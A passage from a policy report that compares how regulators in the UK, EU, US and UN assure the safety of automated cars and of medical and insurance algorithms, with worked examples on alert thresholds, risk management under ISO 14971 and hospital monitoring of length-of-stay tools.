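- Cars should anticipate hazards and adapt to conditions. A test of this could examine how fast a car approaches a school at drop-off time as well as how quickly it brakes.

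The draft also asks for smooth driving, and respondents to an earlier consultation said careful drivers avoid harsh braking. Examiners will have to treat smoothness with caution. A test drive is likely to include a few needless stops but no missed pedestrians, so scoring smoothness would favour a car with a high braking threshold.

The draft United Nations regulation uses the same standard of a competent and careful driver. The UN's vehicle forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), but it is not yet binding. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the regulation would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries objected within six months. A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*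 expected it to enter into force in January 2027.

The rules would require manufacturers to have a safety case, a company-wide safety management system and a process for monitoring cars in service. Japan's representative said the rules rely on these more than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A parallel text, the Global Technical Regulation, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that an approval authority would review the safety case under the UN regulation, and a designated assessor would review it under the Global Technical Regulation.

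The draft Global Technical Regulation sets no numerical limits on performance, but some of its general requirements are strict. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes provisions that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that the system must aim to reduce the severity of a crash it can't avoid. Uber's ban on braking hard just to soften an impact would have breached the second provision.

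The draft UN regulation also has a paragraph on unreasonable disruption of traffic. British officials proposed guidance on it in April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). The proposal clarifies that a car may slow for traffic lights or wait to turn even if others have to adjust their speed. Otherwise, a developer could cite the duty to keep traffic moving as a reason for assertive driving. The guidance would still leave developers to justify harder choices, such as whether a car should clear the road after a collision.

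After approval, manufacturers would have to report safety problems. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to remove a reference to reduced safety margins from the explanation of what manufacturers must report. If they then stopped reporting such reductions, regulators would lose one of the best early signs of a poorly chosen weight, since margins shrink long before crashes become frequent enough to measure.

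### Permits, crash reports and recalls in the United States

The United States has no federal approval process for a car's driving decisions. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mostly concern conventional equipment. Sidley notes that the law requires these standards to be specific and objective, so a requirement to submit a persuasive safety case would not fit easily among them.

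After the Uber crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA to make safety self-assessments compulsory. NHTSA (2020) declined, arguing that developers did not agree on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest way to improve transparency and safety. Koopman reports that the NTSB rated this response unacceptable, but the NTSB's recommendations are not binding.

Several federal proposals would change this system to varying degrees:

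- In January 2025 NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which companies would accept independent assessments and report more data. A voluntary scheme would miss companies that chose not to join.
- In September 2025 NHTSA announced plans to revise standards that assume a human driver, such as those for windscreen wipers. These revisions would make it easier to sell cars without manual controls but would not test how they drive.
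- In January 2026 NHTSA invited comments on the UN text, in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Adopting any of it would require a separate national process, which Sidley considers very unlikely.
- In February 2026 Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace much of the current mixture of state rules.

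Koopman suggests adding federal tests of how cars behave at school buses, stop signs, red lights, crosswalks and railway crossings. The tests would keep clearly incapable cars off the road, though they would not prove that a car is safe. They would also give NHTSA a firmer basis for a recall when a car passes a test but later breaks the rule it covers.

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and advanced driver assistance. These reports can reveal a pattern across a fleet, but only after crashes have happened. If a Waymo car illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, there is no crash to report, even though the violation may be the clearest sign that something is wrong.

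NHTSA can also order recalls, which can work earlier. According to Koopman and Widen, NHTSA looks for a behaviour or defect that it can link to a pattern of losses. Its attention has also led to recalls without any known injury, as with Tesla's rolling stops and Waymo's school bus violations, but these came after the companies had released the behaviour to the public. A recall also depends on the manufacturer finding the right cause, and most of the school bus incidents that NHTSA identified happened after Waymo's fix.

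California also requires permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles, with separate ones for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. The state's Public Utilities Commission licenses passenger services. An applicant for deployment must certify that it designed its cars to comply with traffic law. That certification could catch a driving rule that openly breaks the law, such as one allowing rolling stops, but a braking threshold can be far too high without violating any particular law.

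The department can also suspend a permit, as it did with Cruise three weeks after the dragging. Since July 2026, California law has let police send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule, which creates a record even if nobody is hurt. Koopman proposes that states adopt a points system like the one for human drivers, under which repeated dangerous violations would force a company to stop operating or avoid the situations where they occur. He argues that a person who had broken school bus rules dozens of times would probably have lost their licence.

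Whether any of these tools can catch a poorly weighted objective before a crash depends on when they apply and what the reviewer sees.

| Tool | When it applies | Can it catch the problem before a crash? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Design | Rarely, because the car is working as designed |
| ISO 21448 and safety cases | Design and updates | Yes, if the developer analyses the trade-off honestly |
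| RSS | While driving | It can block some dangerous manoeuvres, if its assumptions and the car's perception are sound |
| British authorisation and UN approval | Before use on the road | Yes, if reviewers see the thresholds or test the right situations |
| California permits | Before testing and deployment, and through suspension | Sometimes, mainly if the behaviour breaks traffic law |
| Federal crash reports | After a crash | No, though they may help to prevent the next one |
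| Federal recalls | After release | Sometimes, if violations come to light first |

### Average crash rates or behaviour

Regulators and companies also disagree about what should count as evidence of safety. Some judge an automated fleet by whether it crashes less often than human drivers, a test known as positive risk balance. Others look at how the cars behave in particular situations and who bears the remaining risk.

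The case for judging automated cars by their average safety is that people most want fewer deaths and injuries on the road. A reader who commented on Koopman's article on the school bus violations argued that if automated cars are much safer overall but worse in a few rare situations, the trade may be worth making, especially since most human drivers speed or roll through stop signs every day. *Automated vehicles* cites research on insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 92% fewer claims for bodily injury than human drivers.

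Strict rules about behaviour could then lead to more deaths. Suppose that human drivers would kill 100 people over the distance an automated fleet covers in a year, and the fleet kills 20. If a regulator suspended the whole fleet for a year to correct a fault responsible for one of those 20 deaths, and people drove themselves instead, 80 more people would die than if the fleet had kept running. Delaying approval until a car behaves perfectly has a similar effect.

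That argument is strongest against suspending an entire fleet and much weaker against narrower measures, such as keeping the cars away from school buses at pick-up times or putting safety drivers in the cars until the company has fixed the fault.

The case for judging behaviour is partly about fairness. Koopman and Widen imagine a system that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. For example, deaths might fall from 80 to 10 among people in vehicles but rise from 20 to 40 among pedestrians, who gain little from the cars and never agreed to the added risk. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, similarly warned that aggregate comparisons with human drivers could hide important differences.

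Average safety figures also take a long time to collect and are hard to interpret. The British government decided against a numerical target partly because early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results, and partly because there will be no collision data when it has to decide whether to authorise a car. Differences in road types and reporting practices also make it difficult to choose a human benchmark. Even a sound comparison with human drivers may be too narrow. Koopman and Widen point out that robotaxis as safe as ordinary cars could still increase deaths if they drew passengers away from buses and trains, which are far safer.

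The Automated Vehicles Act combines the two approaches by aiming both for cars that match careful and competent drivers and for safer roads overall. The government intends to test how vehicles behave before authorisation and then report each year on how the fleet performs. In deciding on recalls, NHTSA has not historically considered whether a vehicle reduces risk on balance, according to Koopman and Widen.

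A car's behaviour is a better guide than its average crash rate to whether its objective makes the right trade-offs. Comparing a fleet's average crash rate with that of human drivers can help a regulator decide whether to let the fleet replace them, but to judge a threshold or weight, a developer has to compare the same car under different settings. If a fleet kills 20 people where human drivers would have killed 100, but would kill only 15 with a lower braking threshold, the 80% improvement doesn't reveal the five avoidable deaths. The company could defend the higher threshold only by showing that the lower one would cause comparable harm in some other way, such as rear-end collisions.

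## How the safety of medical algorithms is assured

Unlike automated cars, many medical devices in the United States need a federal regulator's permission before they go on sale. This requirement can apply to an algorithm only if it legally counts as a medical device, and most of the tools that insurers and hospitals use to ration care probably don't.

### What counts as a device in the United States

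The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including software for administrative support of health care facilities. FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator* quotes the statute's list of such support, which includes appointment schedules, admissions, population health management, decisions on eligibility for health benefits, and the use of past claims to predict future use of care.

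Another exclusion covers some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps professionals make decisions about a patient. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), such software must meet four criteria to escape regulation as a device:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns. A single blood glucose result is acceptable, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor is a pattern.
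2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The FDA relaxed its reading of the third criterion in January 2026. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) explains that under the 2022 guidance, software that gave one specific answer instead of a list of options counted as a device. The agency now doesn't intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics had argued that the 2022 guidance imposed conditions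 with no basis in the statute.

Urgency still affects whether software qualifies for the relaxed policy. In FDA's public briefing *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials explained that a score for a patient's future risk of heart disease can qualify. A score for the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours does not, because the doctor lacks time to examine the reasoning behind it. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke remains a device for the same reason. The officials noted that automation bias increases when staff have to act quickly.

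Hospitals can create the same time pressure with software that isn't meant for urgent decisions. A doctor who receives 60 recommendations in a shift and needs three minutes to check each one properly would need three hours. If the hospital allows half an hour, the doctor can check ten and has to accept or reject the other 50 with little or no checking. The software may still meet the fourth criterion, which concerns how its maker intends professionals to use it, not how many professionals a hospital employs.

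### Tools that escape device review

The administrative exclusion covers software that can change what care a patient receives. This table applies the statute to the kinds of tools hospitals and insurers use. The FDA has not ruled on these particular products.

| Tool | Likely US status | How it could affect a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment scheduling | Administrative | Long waits for people likely to miss appointments |
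| Selection for care management by predicted cost | Administrative | No extra help for sick patients whose care has been cheap |
| Discharge forecast for bed planning | Administrative | Pressure to leave before the patient is ready |
| Insurer's length-of-stay forecast | Probably not a device | Early end to paid nursing care |
| Sepsis alert | Device | Late treatment if the alert fails to appear |

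The insurer's forecast is the least certain entry. The statute mentions benefit eligibility but refers to support for a health care facility, and an insurer is not a health care facility. An insurer could also argue that its forecast needs no exclusion because it doesn't diagnose or treat anyone and so doesn't meet the definition of a device.

Two products with identical code can face different requirements if their intended uses differ. A hospital might buy a model that predicts which patients will be ready to leave tomorrow so that it can plan how many beds to keep open. If the seller instead marketed the model as advice to doctors on whether a patient was fit for discharge, it would have to meet the four criteria for decision support. The code does not prevent a ward manager from using the bed-planning version to press doctors for discharges.

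The FDA also learns little about harm from excluded software. Its *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024) lists only one adverse event report for administrative software in the two years to July 2024. A radiology system had failed to send an examination to the scheduling queue when a user moved to another examination before saving their notes. Nobody reported an injury, but the delay could have affected care. The agency found that excluded software had more benefits than risks overall, but acknowledged that nobody has to report adverse events involving it. One report in two years is therefore almost no evidence that such software is safe. A patient who deteriorates at home after an early discharge is also unlikely to know that a forecast played any part.

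In July 2026 the FDA asked for evidence for its next report, including evidence on alert fatigue and overreliance, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims (2026). FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) explains that the agency can bring an administrative function back under device rules if it finds that serious harm to health is reasonably likely and follows certain procedures. With so few reports, the agency would struggle to assemble the evidence for such a finding.

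### The European and British boundaries

The European Union also excludes administrative systems from its device rules, but it regulates more decision-support software. Under EU guidance that the Commission revised in June 2025, a marked-up copy of which was published by the German trade association Pharma Deutschland, hospital systems for admission, scheduling, insurance and billing are not devices. Software that combines medical knowledge with a patient's data to recommend a diagnosis or treatment is a device, and the guidance has no general exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can check.

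The European approach can also cover software that sets priorities. In an earlier version of the guidance, the European Commission classed a laboratory module as a device if it judged how critical each test was and reordered the queue using patient data. The United States lists laboratory workflow as an administrative function. A seller might therefore face different rules for similar software, depending on whether the queue reflects clinical need.

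The revised guidance also requires manufacturers of products that mix medical and administrative modules to assess how a scheduling function affects the safety of the whole product, if that function is essential to the product's medical purpose. However, software counts as a device only if it is for the benefit of individual patients, a test included in the European Commission's decision chart, *Is your software a Medical Device Software?* A forecast of next week's demand for beds would fail that test.

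Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) looks closely at whether clinicians can check the software's work. Purely administrative booking software is unlikely to be a medical device, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Decision support software may be one if it interprets data and the clinician doesn't review the raw data. *MHRA releases updated guidance on medical device software and apps*, by the law firm CMS, gives cardiovascular risk scores as an example of a calculation that users can't easily verify. The MHRA is likely to treat such a score as a device, while the US FDA may choose not to enforce its rules against a very similar product.

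### Risk management under ISO 14971

Medical device manufacturers generally follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and requires manufacturers to decide what risk is acceptable before they assess the product.

Suppose a triage tool alerts emergency staff to patients who are likely to deteriorate. The department sees 100,000 patients a year, of whom 1,000 deteriorate. Staff complained about false alarms, so the manufacturer raised the alert threshold. The number of alerts fell from 10,000 a year to 4,000, but the tool now flags 700 of the 1,000 patients who deteriorate, down from 850. Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer would analyse the change like this:

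1. **Hazard.** The source of possible harm is a low score for a patient who is getting worse.
2. **Sequence of events.** The patient scores just under the new threshold and no alert appears. A nurse with a full waiting room takes the silence as reassurance, and treatment starts two hours late.
3. **Harm.** The patient suffers organ failure or dies. The manufacturer rates the severity of each outcome.
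4. **Probability.** The manufacturer multiplies the chance that a patient ends up in this situation by the chance that the situation leads to harm.
5. **Evaluation.** It compares the risk with the limit it set in advance.
6. **Control.** It looks first for a safer design, then for protective measures such as a second check, and only then relies on warnings and training.
7. **Residual risk.** It estimates the risk that remains, including any new risk created by the controls, and decides whether the product as a whole is acceptable.

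In the fourth step, we assume that 2% of deteriorating patients who get no prompt response to an alert suffer serious harm. The others recover, or staff notice them in time without the software. At the old threshold, staff responded promptly to 80% of correct alerts, so 680 patients got prompt help and 320 did not. At 2%, that gives an estimated 6.4 cases of serious harm a year. The table shows how the estimate changes.

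| Design | Patients who get a prompt response | Serious harms a year |
|---|---|---|
| Old threshold, staff act on 80% of correct alerts | 680 | 6.4 |
| New threshold, staff still act on 80% | 560 | 8.8 |
| New threshold, staff act on 95% | 665 | 6.7 |
| As above, with a nurse reviewing scores between the two thresholds | 755 | 4.9 |

Cutting false alarms could improve safety, because staff who see fewer of them may take the remaining alerts more seriously. But the response rate would have to rise from 80% to 97% just to make up for the patients the tool no longer flags. A manufacturer that reported only the 60% fall in alerts would be hiding that condition.

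The last row adds a control: a nurse reviews the patients who score between the two thresholds, about 16 a day. The example assumes that the nurse finds 90 of the 150 who will deteriorate. ISO 14971 then requires the manufacturer to consider what the nurse would otherwise have been doing. If the reviews take time away from other sick patients, some of the gain is lost.

The standard shares a weakness with ISO 21448 for cars in that it sets no numerical limit of its own. A manufacturer that set its acceptable limit at ten serious harms per 100,000 patients could approve all four designs, including the one that increases harm by more than a third.

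### Safety, cost and later changes

European law narrows that freedom. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, which it defines as reducing them until a further reduction would worsen the balance between benefit and risk. Cost is not part of that definition. A manufacturer that met its own limit of ten harms would still have to build the list for the nurse, even if it was expensive to develop, if the list made the tool safer without making it less useful.

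The manufacturer could still defend a higher alert threshold on clinical grounds by showing that staff respond better to fewer alerts. Requiring a clinical justification is stricter than using the weighted sums found in driving research, where a large enough gain in speed can outweigh a collision. But device law binds the manufacturer and doesn't control a hospital's staffing decisions, such as whether to pay for a nurse to respond to the tool's alerts.

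Changing a threshold after approval can alter a product as much as changing its algorithm. US law lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. Later changes that stay within the plan don't need a new application.

For the triage tool, a plan might allow any threshold that flags at least 80% of deteriorating patients in a test on recent records from several hospitals. The manufacturer could then adjust the old threshold slightly without seeking approval again. The new threshold would fall outside the plan because it flags only 70%. A plan that limited only the number of false alarms would have allowed it. In the EU, too, manufacturers must evaluate how a change to a product's function or design affects its legal status and risk class.

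Manufacturers must also monitor devices in use and report serious incidents. Complaints are a poor way to detect a badly chosen threshold, because false alarms annoy staff every day but staff see nothing to complain about when an alert is missing. Monitoring should therefore start with patients who deteriorated and check their earlier scores. In the example, a monthly review of about 83 patients would show the share flagged falling from around 85% to 70% within a few months.

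### England's clinical safety standards

England has safety standards for health software that apply whether or not it is a medical device. Under DCB0129, manufacturers of health IT systems must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. Under DCB0160, hospitals and other care organisations that use these systems must assess the risks of using them in their own setting. The first versions of the standards date from 2009, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

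The evidence resembles a safety case for an automated car. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* asks manufacturers for a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log that follows each hazard from discovery through to monitoring. An entry for a discharge forecast might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Staff treat the forecast date as a deadline |
| Cause | The ward's performance report counts patients who stay past the date |
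| Possible harm | A patient goes home too early and deteriorates |
| Manufacturer's control | The screen shows a range of dates and the reasons for them |
| Hospital's control | Managers don't use the forecast to judge wards or staff |
| Monitoring | Readmissions and deaths after discharge, by ward |

Both the manufacturer and the hospital have to act on this hazard, because the manufacturer can't control how managers judge a ward and the hospital can't easily redesign the screen. US device review would probably never consider the hazard, because the forecast is administrative.

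The standards have less legal force than some of the guidance on them implies. The national review explains that health bodies currently have a duty only to "have regard to" the standards. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, however, describes compliance as legally required for developers, and the version for adopters tells them not to adopt technology that falls short. Recent laws allow the government to require compliance from health bodies and IT suppliers, and NHS England expects future versions of the standards to use those powers.

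Between January and July 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and clinical safety officers. All the groups wanted the requirements to stay mandatory. They also found gaps in how the requirements cover AI and monitoring after a system goes live, and thought the compliance checks were too weak. A public consultation on the standards closed on 11 September 2026. Until NHS England revises them, a hospital could hold a complete set of documents and still have no specific method for testing an AI tool.

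### Silent trials and local testing

Hospitals can test a tool on their own patients before staff use it. In a silent trial, the tool runs on live data but staff don't see its output. The hospital then compares the tool's predictions with what happened.

A model may perform much worse in a new hospital than it did for its developer. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis model on past records from the University of Michigan's hospitals. At the threshold studied, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while generating alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

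A silent trial of the triage tool could compare both thresholds on the same patients. In eight weeks the department would see about 15,000 people, roughly 150 of whom would deteriorate. That is enough to estimate the share of them flagged at the old threshold to within about six percentage points, so the hospital would very probably notice the drop to 70%. It would not learn whether staff respond better to fewer alerts, because staff would see none. Testing that would require a second stage in which some wards or shifts use the tool and others don't.

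*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias. About a quarter of all hospitals were therefore using models without having checked their accuracy locally. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to test, so patients at poorer hospitals are more exposed to untested models.

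These figures are self-reported by hospitals and give little information about the quality of the tests. A hospital that checked one model once may count as having tested locally, even if it never examined its scheduling software. Each hospital needs a named person or committee with a list of every model in use, including administrative ones, and the authority to switch a model off.

### Balancing measures for a length-of-stay tool

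Once a tool is in use, the hospital can track balancing measures, ideally with limits set in advance, as in the MASAI trial.

Suppose a hospital discharges 2,000 patients a month and introduces a tool that forecasts when each one can leave. It hopes to shorten the average stay by 0.3 days, which would save 600 bed-days a month. Before the tool, 15% of patients returned within 30 days and 1% died within 30 days of leaving. The hospital might adopt these rules:

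| Measure | Expected each month | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Bed-days saved | 600 | Stop using the tool if it saves fewer than 200 a month after six months |
| Readmissions within 30 days | 300 | Pause if there are more than 320 in two consecutive months |
| Deaths within 30 days of discharge | 20 | Two senior doctors review every case. Pause if they judge that an early discharge guided by the tool probably contributed |
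| Complaints about leaving too soon | 6 | Investigate each one. Pause if the hospital upholds three in a quarter |

The limit of 320 readmissions is a compromise, since a lower limit would detect harm sooner but cause more needless pauses. If the true rate stayed at 15%, chance alone would trigger a pause about once every nine years. If it rose to 16%, the hospital would pause the tool after about six months on average, by which time the tool might have caused around 125 extra readmissions. If it rose to 17%, the average delay would be about two and a half months.

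Deaths need individual review because ordinary variation could easily hide a 10% increase, which is two extra deaths a month. The hospital would have to use death registrations as well as its own records, or it would miss people who died at home.

The hospital must also apply the limits separately from its count of bed-days saved. If a readmitted patient stays six days on average, it would take 100 extra readmissions a month to use up the 600 bed-days saved, so a hospital that looked only at net bed-days would keep using the tool until the readmission rate reached 20%. The overall readmission rate can also hide a larger rise in one group. If patients from poorer neighbourhoods make up a fifth of discharges and their readmission rate rises from 15% to 19%, the overall rate rises by only 0.8 points. The hospital should check the measures separately for such groups, though it would need longer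 to detect a change in each.

### Laws on coverage algorithms

Insurers' coverage tools fall outside most of these systems, so lawmakers have regulated the coverage decision directly. Since January 2024, US rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to consider the individual patient's medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes when deciding whether care is medically necessary. A physician or another suitably qualified professional must review any denial based on medical necessity.

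CMS, the US Medicare agency, explained in February 2024 how its coverage rule applies to forecasts. An insurer may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care, but it may not end coverage on that prediction alone and must first reassess the patient's condition. The rule would have prohibited what the plaintiffs allege about nH Predict if it had been in force earlier. It does not stop an insurer from using a forecast to schedule reviews, which UnitedHealth acknowledges doing.

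California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, known as SB 1120, took effect in January 2025. It goes further in several respects:

- The software must consider the patient's own clinical history and circumstances, and may not base its decision solely on data about a group.
- Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field may deny, delay or reduce care on the grounds that it is not medically necessary.
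- The insurer must periodically review the tool's performance and outcomes, and state regulators may inspect it.

The requirement on group data addresses the use of an average stay as a limit on an individual's care. The required reviews of outcomes could also reveal a pattern of wrongful denials that no single appeal would show. However, federal law overrode most of the state-law claims in the UnitedHealth case, and it could also keep California's law from protecting patients in Medicare Advantage plans.

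Other states followed in 2025. Maryland adopted requirements similar to California's. Arizona requires a medical director to personally review each denial, and Texas bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make all or part of an adverse decision. Nebraska prohibits insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a denial. This rule is easier to satisfy, because an insurer could argue that a physician who spent a few seconds approving the software's recommendation had supplied a second basis.

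There is little public evidence of enforcement. The best-known challenge, the UnitedHealth lawsuit, relies on promises in the company's plan documents, not on these newer rules. CMS also proposed additional safeguards for AI in Medicare Advantage in late 2024 but left them out of its final rule the following April. To enforce the existing rules, regulators will need the forecasts themselves and records of how long physicians spent on each case. Denial letters are not enough, because they can contain a physician's signature and a clinical reason even if a forecast prompted the decision.

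### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will add duties for systems it classes as high-risk, but lawmakers have postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the deadline to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices that need an outside body's assessment, the deadline is now 2 August 2028.

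The duties include risk management throughout the system's life, checks on training data, automatic record-keeping, human oversight and monitoring after sale. Record-keeping could make it much easier to trace a harm to a threshold, since investigators would have the system's outputs as well as the patient's notes.

The Act's own list of high-risk systems covers some software that device law may miss. It includes systems that triage emergency patients, systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health services, and systems that insurers use to assess risk and set prices for health insurance. A private insurer's forecast of when to stop paying for nursing care does not clearly fit any of these categories, and neither does a hospital's discharge forecast or scheduling software. The tools that are not subject to device review could therefore also fall outside the Act's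 high-risk duties.
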